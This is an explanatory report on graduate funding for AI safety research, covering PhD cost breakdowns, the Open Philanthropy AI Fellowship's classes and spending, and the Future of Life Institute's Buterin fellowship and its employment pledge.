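# PhD Fellowships and Graduate Funding for AI Safety Research

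## How is a PhD paid for, and what does a safety fellowship change?

A PhD fellowship is money that a funder gives to a named student instead of a professor's project, to cover living costs, tuition or research. Since 2018 a handful of foundations have offered fellowships to students who work, or might later work, on AI safety, which is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The two main programmes have been the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, run by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Smaller grantmakers have covered parts of a degree, and governments have paid for doctoral training in related subjects.

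Most doctoral students in machine learning are already paid, so a safety fellowship often replaces other funding. Its effect depends on who would otherwise have paid the student and what work that pay required.

### How a machine learning PhD works

A PhD is research training that ends in a thesis, which in machine learning usually draws on several published papers. American students often start straight after a bachelor's degree and spend part of the first two years on courses. People who finished US computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. British doctorates take three or four years. In continental Europe, students normally take a master's degree first, then spend roughly three to five years on the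 doctorate, in many countries as salaried employees of the university. A five-year award is therefore long enough for a British PhD but not for the typical American one.

Each PhD student works under a professor called an advisor (in the UK, a supervisor). The advisor helps choose research problems, criticises drafts, often provides computing and collaborators, and later writes the letters of recommendation that academic employers ask for. In American computer science, the advisor often funds the student as well.

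A research assistantship pays a student out of a professor's grant, usually for work on that grant's subject. It was the main source of support for more than half of those who finished US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. A teaching assistantship pays for running classes and marking. Universities also give fellowships from their own funds, often to new students, as do outside bodies such as government agencies, companies and foundations. Students mix these sources. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *EECS Guidelines Regarding External Fellowship Awards* (2024) describes combinations of teaching, research and fellowship pay as common even within one semester. The electrical engineering and computer science department there requires twelve months of support a year, made up of a stipend (the part that pays living costs), tuition and health insurance.

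Britain mostly funds PhDs through studentships, which cover fees and pay a stipend. *Guidance for training grant holders*, from the national research funder UKRI, sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for 2026–27. The stipend rises to £23,805 in London, and the grant usually lasts for the whole degree, according to Prospects' *Research Council funding*. Some studentships come through a Centre for Doctoral Training, a publicly funded centre that recruits and trains a group of students each year on one theme.

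Portable funding is money that a student can take to a university and advisor of their choice, unlike a place paid for by one professor's grant. A top-up adds to a student's existing funding instead of replacing it. The university can also top up an outside award. When an award falls short of the department's standard, MIT treats it as the student's main funding and fills the gap with an assistantship or another fellowship.

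### What one student costs for a year

For a doctoral student in computer science at MIT in 2026–27, the standard fellowship stipend is $4,397 a month, or $52,764 a year. MIT's *Cost of attendance* lists $66,720 for nine months of tuition, $420 in fees and $5,148 for health insurance. This example excludes summer tuition, which MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists at $23,055, because the schedule notes a subsidy for graduate students. It also assumes the student spends $10,000 on conference travel and rented computing.

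An assistantship also incurs overhead, the percentage that a university adds to a research grant for buildings, administration and other shared costs. MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* lists a provisional rate of 62% for the 2027 fiscal year. On a federal grant, overhead applies to the assistant's pay, travel and rented computing, but not to tuition. MIT covers 55% of an assistant's tuition and leaves 45% for the professor's grant, according to its *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). It also pays the insurance premium for students with full-year research appointments.

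The cost breakdown below assumes that the outside fellowship covers a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and a $10,000 research fund, but no overhead. Both large safety programmes have offered roughly these amounts.

| Item | Under a research assistantship | Under an outside fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend, $52,764 | Professor's grant | Fellowship $40,000; advisor $12,764 |
| Tuition, $66,720 | Professor's grant $30,024; MIT $36,696 | Fellowship |
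| Fees, $420 | Student | Fellowship |
| Health insurance, $5,148 | MIT | Advisor |
| Travel and computing, $10,000 | Professor's grant | Fellowship |
| Overhead at 62% | Professor's grant $38,914 | None |
| **Total** | **$173,966** | **$135,052** |
| Share of the main payer | Professor's grant $131,702 | Fellowship $117,140 |

The assistant's stipend here is approximate because assistants at MIT, unlike fellows, bargain through a union. *Update on GSU negotiations* (Darmofal, 2026) reported that the university had offered assistants the same 3% raise as fellows and that the union had declined it. Graduate workers ratified a new contract in November, according to *MIT/Harvard strike scorecard* (Okoli, 2026), so assistants' actual pay may differ somewhat from the fellows' rate.

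The advisor gains most when a student moves from an assistantship to a fellowship. An assistant costs the advisor's grant about $132,000 a year, while a fellow costs the advisor about $18,000, a saving of nearly $114,000. The university roughly breaks even, since it loses $38,914 in overhead but no longer has to cover $41,844 in tuition and insurance. MIT sets the price of tuition, so neither total measures the resources a student actually uses.

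A student could easily overlook the $18,000 gap by assuming that a "full" fellowship pays for everything. MIT estimates that twelve months of housing, food, transport, books and personal spending cost $48,972, well above a $40,000 stipend. The computer science department expects the advisor to cover a shortfall, and if the advisor cannot, the student has to. The department also pays a premium rate to students whose outside awards exceed $10,000, which would widen the gap. If the advisor closes the gap with a federal grant, overhead on the extra stipend adds about $7,900. If the funder agrees to count insurance among the fees, the gap might not include it.

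MIT is an expensive case. Georgia Tech tells its science faculty to request $37,500 for an assistant's stipend in 2026–27 (*Planning Proposal Budgets*), so a $40,000 award would cover the full stipend there. At the University of North Carolina, a computer science assistant cost $65,879 before overhead in 2023–24, only $11,080 of it for tuition, according to UNC's *Student Compensation* (2023). The British minimum stipend and fee total £27,043, about a third of what the fellowship in the example spends on stipend, tuition and fees. A funder that promises to pay tuition wherever the student goes is therefore committing to very different amounts for different students.

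### What a funder may hope to buy

The most direct benefit a safety fellowship could have is an extra researcher, someone who would otherwise have left research or never entered AI safety. But an applicant strong enough to win a national competition would probably have found a paid place anyway. In the 2024 figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 87% of new computer science PhDs had received tuition remission, meaning that someone had waived or paid at least part of their tuition. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applications, welcomed students who already had funding if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page sets a stricter condition for students who are already enrolled, which is that they should lack other funding for work on existential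 safety. This means research to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

A fellowship can still add a researcher by freeing money for someone else. MIT does not usually consider students for its own awards while they hold a national fellowship, so its award can go to another student. In the budget above, the advisor saves enough to cover most of the cost of a second assistant. But that assistant would work on the grant's topic, which may have nothing to do with safety, and the advisor must have time to supervise one more person.

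This route looks more promising when universities are short of money. In a letter to The Tech (2026), *Re: MIT's financial records contradict its claims of austerity*, MIT's vice chancellor described lower tuition revenue and a rise in the tax on endowment returns from 1.4% to 8.0%, and said that the central budget pays for a significant part of graduate stipends and benefits. Outside money may save a place that a department would otherwise cut, but if the department would have filled the place anyway, the money mostly relieves its budget.

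Some funders may accept that the student will do a PhD anyway and pay for a change of topic. This requires a student who is interested enough in safety to work on it but wouldn't do so without the award. Such students are hard to identify, since the applicants who write most convincingly about safety have often already decided to study it. The student also needs an advisor who will supervise the new topic. Occasionally, a student who arrives with funding and a good question gets the professor working on safety too, and the award can then have an effect beyond the degree.

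A fellowship also frees a student from a professor's grant, though the student can use that freedom for any topic. A research assistant has to work on a project that a sponsor has already funded. A fellow can switch to a better line of research, provided that the fellowship covers nearly all of the costs. In the MIT example, the $12,764 shortfall is 24% of the stipend, and if the advisor covers it through an assistantship, the student is back on the grant for about a quarter of an appointment. Even fully funded fellows still depend on their advisor for attention, computing and recommendations, and MIT allows them to take part in sponsored projects if the advisor sets clear expectations.

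The independence a fellowship gives students may also mean they get less training from their professors. According to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, professors have a stronger reason to train research assistants, whose work feeds directly into the professors' own output, than students with outside funding. The paper cites a study of biomedical PhDs by Blume-Kohout and Adhikari, which found that those funded mainly by research assistantships were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely to take a research and development job than those on fellowships. The gap may not carry over to machine learning, where many students depend less on laboratories than biomedical students do.

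A fellowship gives a student more time for research if they would otherwise have taught for several terms or held an assistantship that had little to do with their thesis. If the assistantship already pays for thesis work, the fellowship frees up almost no time. A larger stipend could also free up time by removing the need for a side job or a long commute, but universities limit how much a student can receive. MIT generally caps a student's stipend or salary at 15% above its guideline, which for doctoral fellows means $60,678 in 2026–27. It may also ask a fellow with a full-time paid summer internship to give up the summer stipend.

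Open Philanthropy emphasized community. Its 2020 announcement, as published in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship now accepting applications* (2020), gave fellows "a broad mandate" to think through which research was likely to be most valuable and to form a community with like-minded students and professors. The community is useful only if fellows meet people they would not otherwise have met, and if those contacts change what they study or where they later work. Neither requires paying $67,000 in tuition, so a funder that mainly wants a community could pay for meetings and modest top-ups for students who already have other funding, and reach many more of them.

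A fellowship can also raise the prestige of AI safety. If respected young researchers hold an award with AI safety in its description, professors and other students may take the field more seriously. This can work even when every recipient would have had a funded PhD anyway, but the wider field must admire the fellows, and colleagues must connect the award with safety. A programme raises prestige most reliably by choosing students who would succeed without help. This conflicts with the aim of adding researchers, which is best served by choosing capable students who would otherwise have gone without a place. A programme that ranks applicants purely on academic record is in effect putting prestige first.

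Several of these benefits depend on what fellows do after their funding ends. Retention is the share of former fellows who work on AI safety at a stated date, under a stated definition of safety work. It is easier to measure than what fellows would have done without the fellowship, so it is easy to read too much into it. A programme can have very high retention without having changed anyone's path if it selects people already committed to the field. A programme that funds undecided students may have a larger effect even if half of them leave.

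### Programmes from 2018 to December 2026

The two main philanthropic funders have run three programmes that pay for whole doctorates, and none was taking applications in December 2026. Open Philanthropy chose its last class of fellows in April 2022, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page. The Future of Life Institute is reassessing its fellowships and has given no date for new applications. Its governance programme is also paused, according to the institute's *US China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* page.

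| Programme | Years | Funder | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Classes 2018–2022 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Closed |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety | Calls 2021–2025 | Future of Life Institute | Closed; under review |
| US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship | Latest call ended November 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Closed; under review |

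## How did the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship select and support students?

Open Philanthropy ran its AI Fellowship as an annual competition. Between 2018 and 2022, it chose 41 PhD students in five classes and set aside about $9 million for them. In the later rounds, students applied in October, and Open Philanthropy usually made the awards the following April or May.

### Who could apply

Full-time PhD students in any country could apply with any AI research topic, according to UCSB GradPost's account of the 2020 call. Bergal's 2021 call also invited students who had not yet started their PhD, though a few such students had already won places in earlier rounds. Across the five classes, six fellows had not yet started their PhD when Open Philanthropy chose them. The other 35 had, presumably with other funding.

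Bergal posted the 2021 call to a mailing list for women in machine learning on 15 October and particularly encouraged women and members of minorities to apply. Applications were due two weeks later, and letters of recommendation a week after that. Requiring letters probably favoured students who had already worked with a well-known researcher.

Bergal's invitation to students who already had funding was consistent with earlier rounds. Chris Maddison was both a doctoral student at Oxford and a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind when he joined the 2018 class. Lydia T. Liu, chosen in 2019, had received a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle, chosen in 2020, was at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. These students would probably have done PhDs without the award.

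Although the competition was open worldwide, 30 of the 41 fellows studied in the United States. The University of California, Berkeley had twelve, Stanford eleven and MIT four. Six fellows were at Oxford or Cambridge, four were in Switzerland or split their time between Switzerland and Germany, and one was in Toronto. Open Philanthropy did not publish where its applicants studied, so the concentration could reflect who applied, or a preference for students whom leading departments had already admitted.

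### The four criteria

In announcing each class, Open Philanthropy said it had chosen the fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects central to their research. In its 2020 call for applications, it left out careful reasoning and described the last criterion as hoping to make good outcomes from "transformative AI" more likely. It uses that term for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

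In its 2018 announcement, Open Philanthropy said changes on this scale would most likely be good for people, but it also saw significant risks. A student could therefore meet the last criterion whether they were mainly hopeful about AI or feared a catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy did not publish how its staff weighed the four criteria, but its published biographies of the fellows suggest that the academic bar was very high. Of the fifteen fellows in the first two classes, four had already won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

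Applicants' interest in AI's long-term effects is harder to check than their publication records. Reviewers can read what applicants and referees write about the applicants' motives, but an award this large gives applicants good reason to stress whatever the funder cares about. Open Philanthropy also let fellows choose their research freely after they won, so it could not rely on a research plan to keep their work in line with the interest they had expressed.

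None of the criteria required a safety project. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants and helped run the 2020 round, wrote in a forum discussion that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". By contrast, when Open Philanthropy funded two one-off scholarships in 2018, it said it wanted to help the field of technical AI safety grow.

### What the award paid for

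Each year a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 calls all listed these amounts. The stipend they listed was the same for students everywhere, including the expensive San Francisco Bay Area, where 23 of the fellows studied.

Open Philanthropy changed the length of the award in its 2021 call. In 2019 and 2020, it offered funding until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to a Rutgers listing and a UCSB notice. An incoming student could therefore expect five years of support, and a student finishing the second year about three. In 2021, it offered up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal, which made the fellowship more useful to students late in their degrees. Adam Gleave, for example, was in the fifth year of a PhD at Berkeley when he joined the 2022 class, and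 his funding would have ended almost immediately under the earlier rule.

In its announcements for the first four classes, Open Philanthropy also said it planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to get to know each other, hear about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. In 2022 it still described building a community as one of the fellowship's two aims, alongside supporting promising researchers, but no longer mentioned regular gatherings. The announcements describe only plans, so they do not show how often fellows met or whether the meetings affected anyone's research.

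### Applicants and costs by class

The table below uses Open Philanthropy's own figures, except for the 2021 award. Its figures for that class conflict, so the table uses the total that Good Ventures published. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Total award | Average per fellow |
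|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | About 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | About 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | About 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The number of applicants more than doubled between the 2019 and 2020 classes, but the number of places rose only from eight to ten. In 2021, slightly more people applied and the class shrank to five. Over the first four rounds, Open Philanthropy accepted 30 of at least 1,132 applications, or about 2.7%. Some students may have applied more than once, so a given student's chance of eventually winning a place may have been a little higher.

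For the 2021 class, Open Philanthropy reported about $1.0 million for four fellows but published biographies of five: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures reported $1.3 million for five. The $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of one fellow, so the two totals probably date from before and after the class changed size.

Open Philanthropy warned that its totals were estimates, because tuition and exchange rates could change, and it revised some of them. For 2018, its website gives $1,245,000, while Good Ventures gives $1,135,000 for the same seven people. The lower number is close to the "about $1.1 million" in the University of Oxford's notice *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, so Good Ventures seems to have kept the original estimate while Open Philanthropy updated its own. If the same happened in 2021, Open Philanthropy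 first chose five fellows and later cut the total to cover four, perhaps because one of them gave up the award. Neither organisation has explained the difference. With the lower figures, the 2021 acceptance rate would be 1.0% and the average award $250,000.

Funding averaged about $220,000 per fellow across all five classes. Five years of stipend and research money would come to $250,000 before tuition, so Open Philanthropy cannot have expected to support the typical fellow for five years. Most fellows were already partway through a PhD when they won the fellowship.

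The averages also depend on where the fellows studied. In the two cheapest classes per fellow, 2018 and 2022, three of seven and five of eleven fellows were at European universities, where tuition is generally lower than at leading American ones. In 2019, the most expensive year, seven of the eight fellows were at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT, and at least four were in their second year or earlier. Since the yearly stipend was the same for everyone, a high average in this table mostly reflects more years of American tuition.

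### What fellows wanted to study

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow when it selected them. The table below sorts all 41 fellows by the main research interest in their biographies. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, which includes inferring this from people's behavior. Robustness means keeping a system reliable when conditions change or when someone tries to fool it, and interpretability means understanding what happens inside a model. "Theory and basic methods" covers research on why learning algorithms work and on general tools for improving them.

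| Main interest | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | None | Smitha Milli | Leqi Liu | Collin Burns, Tan Zhi-Xuan | Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco, Johannes Treutlein |
| Robustness | Felix Berkenkamp, Aditi Raghunathan | Julius Adebayo, Andrew Ilyas | Peter Henderson, Dan Hendrycks | None | Maksym Andriushchenko, Adam Gleave |
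| Interpretability | Ruth Fong | Pratyusha Kalluri | None | Jesse Mu | None |
| Fairness and social effects | None | Lydia T. Liu | Frances Ding | Meena Jagadeesan | None |
| Theory and basic methods | Chris Maddison | Max Simchowitz | Stanislav Fort, Clare Lyle, Alex Tamkin | None | Daniel Kunin |
| Scaling and efficiency | None | Aidan Gomez | Dami Choi, Cody Coleman | Jared Quincy Davis | None |
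| Reasoning, language and games | Noam Brown, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner | Siddharth Karamcheti | Ethan Perez | None | Qian Huang |

Two of the 25 fellows in the first three classes were mainly interested in alignment, compared with nine of the 16 in the last two. Robustness was the steadiest theme, with two fellows in every class except 2021. Three of the seven fellows in the first class worked mainly on giving AI new abilities in language, problem-solving or strategic games. From 2019 to 2021, each class also included at least one student who wanted to make models larger or cheaper to train, but the 2022 class had none. Open Philanthropy's 2019 announcement reported, for instance, that Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

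Several fellows could have gone in a different row. Raghunathan and Adebayo mentioned fairness as well as reliability, and Ding and Lydia Liu mentioned reliability as well as social effects. Hendrycks, Perez and Gleave were the hardest to place because their work was close to alignment. According to Open Philanthropy, Hendrycks was studying how models perform in unfamiliar situations, but he was also designing tests of how well they match human values. Perez wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot, which raises the problem of how to supervise work that nobody can check. Gleave combined robustness with research on how machines learn human values. If all three were moved to alignment, it would account for four of the 25 fellows in the first three classes and ten of the 16 in the last two, so the shift does not depend on how they are classified.

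Fellows' reasons for caring about AI's effects seem to have changed too. In the Oxford notice about the 2018 award, Fong described interpretability as a way to understand failures such as AI that reflects human biases, and hoped to reduce AI's risks by bringing a wider range of people into its development. Four years later, Jenner wanted alignment techniques that would still work for "arbitrarily powerful future AI systems". Both aims fit the criterion about long-term, large-scale impacts, but they lead to quite different research.

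The published criteria barely changed over this period, so they do not explain the shift. More alignment students may have applied, or reviewers may have come to prefer them. Some students may also have begun to use the word "alignment" for work that an earlier class would have described as reliability or human-computer interaction. Telling these explanations apart would require data on the research interests of unsuccessful applicants, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

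### The awards shared with the Future of Life Institute

Five members of the 2022 class also won fellowships from the Future of Life Institute: Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein. Open Philanthropy's announcement called them Vitalik Buterin "Postdoctoral" Fellows, but all five were current or incoming PhD students. The two funders split the cost of these five equally. Each funder could spend the half it saved on someone else, and the students could list both programmes on their CVs.

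All five shared fellows are in the alignment row of the table, but of the six whom Open Philanthropy funded alone, only Laidlaw and Langosco are. The institute's programme was new and specifically for research on existential safety, so it may have drawn alignment students into applying for both fellowships. But Open Philanthropy still had to choose them, and it had never before picked more than two alignment students in one year.

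The sharing also makes the 2022 class look cheaper than it was. Open Philanthropy did not say whether its $1.84 million total included the institute's half of the shared awards. Good Ventures lists the same amount as its own grant, which suggests that the total excluded the institute's half. In that case, the money covered six full awards and half of five others, equivalent to 8.5 fellows at about $216,000 each. If the shared fellows cost as much as the others, the institute's share would have been roughly $540,000.

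### After the last class

Open Philanthropy lists grants for the five classes and none after 2022, and it does not appear to have published a reason for ending the programme. It did post a notice when it closed its *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which placed people in US government offices and think tanks. At the top of that programme's page, Open Philanthropy tells readers that the fellowship no longer runs and directs them to its funding for individuals.

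In a forum comment from around September 2023, a year after the last class, Bergal wrote in a personal capacity that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for direct work on AI safety, though it still funded people and research groups that it found in other ways. Bergal also said that only one staff member worked full-time on technical AI safety grants and that many grantmakers were very short of time. Bergal was answering a question about another fund and did not mention the fellowship, so the comment is not evidence of why it closed.

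Some fellows may still be receiving money. Five years of support starting in 2022 would last into 2027, and Laidlaw delayed the start of his award until 2023.

Students can now apply to the same funder for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career transitions. It accepts applications all year from people at any career stage. Applicants should be aiming for a career that could reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future, and Coefficient Giving is especially interested in risks from advanced AI and biological catastrophes. A strong machine learning student with no particular career plan could have won the old fellowship on academic merit and a general interest in AI's effects, but would have a weaker case for the current funding than someone who had already decided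 on a career in AI safety.

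## How does the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship work?

The Future of Life Institute launched its PhD fellowship in September 2021 for students who plan to do research on existential safety. Open Philanthropy had a broader focus, looking for strong machine learning students and letting them choose their own topics. By October 2026 the institute had listed 17 PhD fellows. The award can pay for a whole doctorate, but new fellows must promise to give away half their pay if they join a leading AI company soon afterwards.

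### The donor and the first call

The institute's fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers were part of a $25 million, multi-year grant programme to reduce existential risk, which it announced in mid-2021. The money came from cryptocurrency, and Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, credited it to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

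The institute at first aimed its PhD fellowships at students starting in 2022, not existing ones, according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* from CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. By 4 October 2021 the institute had also opened them to current students who would not otherwise have funding for existential safety research. The deadline was 29 October, according to Gilgallon (2021) in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*. Applicants could come from any country and study in any country.

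The institute has kept this two-part rule ever since. In later calls, current students had to explain how the award would make their safety research possible, either because they had no other money to continue it or because they wanted to switch into it from another subject. Open Philanthropy had no such requirement. These explanations are hard to check, since only the student and the advisor know what the advisor's grants would have allowed. Incoming students do not have to give one, so someone with several funded offers from good departments can still win the fellowship.

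### What the award pays for

The Future of Life Institute pays fellows' tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the US, the UK and Canada. It also provides a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs, and invites fellows to events with other researchers. Shortlisted applicants can reclaim the fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes, even if they don't win a fellowship. In its early calls for applications, the institute also invited them to a session about research groups where they could work on existential safety.

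The stipend may have become more generous over time. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, described funding for the stipend of the student's own programme "up to $40,000", whereas the institute now lists a flat $40,000. The difference would matter most in Britain, where the national minimum stipend is well below $40,000. Under the early terms, the institute adjusted the stipend to local conditions in other countries, and its current summary gives no figure for them. CHAI reported that the early terms also included a $10,000 research fund each year, while the current summary mentions only "a $10,000 fund".

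If the fund is annual, a five-year fellowship at MIT would cost the institute about $586,000 at 2026–27 prices. That is more than two and a half times the average Open Philanthropy award, mainly because most Open Philanthropy fellows were already partway through their degrees. Even if all 17 Buterin fellowships had cost that much, the total would be just under $10 million, well below the $25 million the institute announced in 2021. The real total is probably much lower, since several fellows studied in Europe and Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five of the fellowships.

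To receive the funding, competition winners must have a place on a PhD programme, work on existential safety and find an advisor who confirms support for that work. Under the terms for the 2024 class, fellows also had to send the institute a progress report of about one page by 1 July each year.

According to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, the Future of Life Institute has also chosen four postdoctoral fellows. The fellowship offers an $80,000 stipend and a $10,000 research fund, and now comes with the same employment pledge.

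### The classes of 2022 to 2026

The institute received almost 100 applications in total for the first round of PhD and postdoctoral awards. Jones reported that an outside panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. About 9% of applications succeeded, compared with about 2.7% over Open Philanthropy's first four rounds. This doesn't necessarily mean the Buterin award was easier to win, because its topic rule would have put off many strong machine learning students who could have applied to Open Philanthropy, and the first call was open for only a few weeks.

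The table shows the 17 PhD fellows the institute listed in October 2026 and the university it gave for each. The exception is Zhijing Jin, who was at the Max Planck Institute when the panel made its choice and is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

| Class | PhD fellows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Usman Anwar (Cambridge), Stephen Casper (MIT), Xin Cynthia Chen (ETH Zurich), Erik Jenner (Berkeley), Zhijing Jin (Max Planck Institute), Erik Jones (Berkeley), Alexander Pan (Berkeley), Johannes Treutlein (Berkeley) | 8 |
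| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Kayo Yin (Berkeley) | 2 |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey (Stanford), Angira Sharma (Oxford) | 2 |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain (Berkeley), Jared Moore (Stanford) | 2 |
| 2026 | Yawen Duan (Oxford), Lisa Thiergart (Oxford), Joie Zhang (University of Washington) | 3 |

The first class had eight fellows, and later classes had only two or three. The institute's spending fell less steeply than the number of fellows, because Open Philanthropy had shared the cost of five of the first eight. The institute had therefore paid the equivalent of about five and a half full awards for that class.

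Duan's place in the table is uncertain. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 15 fellows and put Duan in the class of 2023, at Cambridge. By October it had added Thiergart and Zhang and moved Duan to Oxford and the class of 2026. Duan may have delayed the award or won a second one, or the earlier list may have had the wrong class. The institute has not explained the change. Moving Duan back to 2023 would give that class three fellows and the latest class two, which would not change the pattern. Since the list has changed at least once, it may also leave out people who declined an award or gave one up.

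Limited money, limited staff time or a deliberate choice seems to have kept the classes small, rather than a shortage of good applicants. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, a forum post by someone who was reviewing PhD applications that year, described most of them as outstanding and argued that the programme could grow without losing quality. However, the reviewer had read only some of the applications and was writing to thank the institute, so the account is not impartial.

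The same reviewer noticed that most of the applications came from a handful of universities. The winners were concentrated too, with six of the 17 at Berkeley, three at Oxford and two at Stanford. Eleven of the 17 were in the United States. Open Philanthropy's fellows were similarly concentrated.

### The US–China governance fellowship

The institute added a PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance in September 2024, for research on how the two countries could reduce the risks of competing over AI. It offers the same stipend, tuition, research fund and refund of application fees as the technical award. Its published terms do not include the employment pledge. Suggested topics on the institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page include which features of AI make agreements harder and what past cooperation on nuclear safety can teach. The class of 2025 was Kayla Blomquist (Oxford),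 John Ferguson (Cambridge) and Ruofei Wang (University of Southern Denmark), and the class of 2026 was Oskar Galeev (Johns Hopkins) and Kristy Loke (King's College London). Only Galeev's university is American, and none is Chinese. One fellowship project at Oxford compares how the United States, China and other states use AI to seek international status.

### What the employment pledge requires

Winners of a technical Buterin fellowship must confirm a short statement about future jobs. They first acknowledge that the institute considers moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies bad for humanity on balance, even to work on a safety team. They do not have to share this view. They then make a promise about money, which is the same whether or not they agree.

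The promise covers companies that are "racing to build AGI/ASI" and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI that far surpasses them. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, so other companies could count. In principle, one of the five could be exempted if it campaigned for binding rules, but it is unclear from the wording who would judge whether it had done enough.

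Fellows owe the donation if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship. The statement sets no end date for the donations, so read literally, a fellow who joined OpenAI after 23 months would have to keep donating for as long as they worked there. The wording is unclear about jobs that start before the fellowship ends, such as a summer internship during the PhD.

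Under the pledge, the fellow must donate half of their gross compensation each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept. The pledge has no process for settling disagreements over the charity, no check on what the fellow earns and no penalty for breaking it, so it may depend largely on the fellow's conscience and reputation.

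Fellows can still work at these companies if they accept the cost. They can take jobs at universities, government institutes, non-profits and other companies without giving anything away.

The institute most likely introduced the pledge for the class of 2025 or 2026, though it does not appear to have announced the date. Chen and Jin, two members of the first class, posted the terms for the 2023 class without mentioning a pledge. In autumn 2023 the forum user mmfli posted the institute's detailed call for the 2024 class in *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, and it did not mention one either. The pledge was on the fellowship's web page by August 2026, nine months after the last call had closed. If the pledge does date from 2025 or 2026, at least 12 of the 17 fellows applied before it existed, and it can have had little influence so far on where fellows work.

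### What the pledge would cost a fellow

Anthropic pays researchers on its own temporary fellowship $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is $200,200 over a full year. A permanent job may pay more, but this figure is convenient for an example. Suppose a former Buterin fellow takes a job in the United States at that rate, with no bonus or stock, and owes 30% of gross pay in taxes.

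The table compares this person's income with and without the pledge. American taxpayers can often deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, so the last column assumes that each dollar donated saves 25 cents in tax. Both tax rates are round numbers for illustration.

| | No pledge | Pledge, no tax relief | Pledge, with tax relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $200,200 | $200,200 | $200,200 |
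| Tax before any relief | $60,060 | $60,060 | $60,060 |
| Donation | $0 | $100,100 | $100,100 |
| Tax saved by donating | $0 | $0 | $25,025 |
| **Left to live on** | **$140,140** | **$40,040** | **$65,065** |

Half of gross pay is much more than half of after-tax pay. Without tax relief, the fellow gives away 71% of after-tax income. A pledge of half of after-tax pay would have cost $70,070, about $30,000 less. With tax relief, the donation still reduces after-tax income by 54%.

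Stock could make the pledge harder to keep. Employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares when they choose, so a fellow might owe half of something they cannot yet sell. The pledge does not specify whether the fellow should donate the options or wait and donate the proceeds.

At this salary, the pledge removes most of the financial reason to choose a company over a university. With tax relief, the fellow keeps about as much as someone on a $93,000 salary taxed at 30%, which is not far above the institute's postdoctoral stipend. The incentive returns at much higher salaries, because a researcher on $600,000 could give away half and, with tax relief, still live far better than a postdoctoral researcher.

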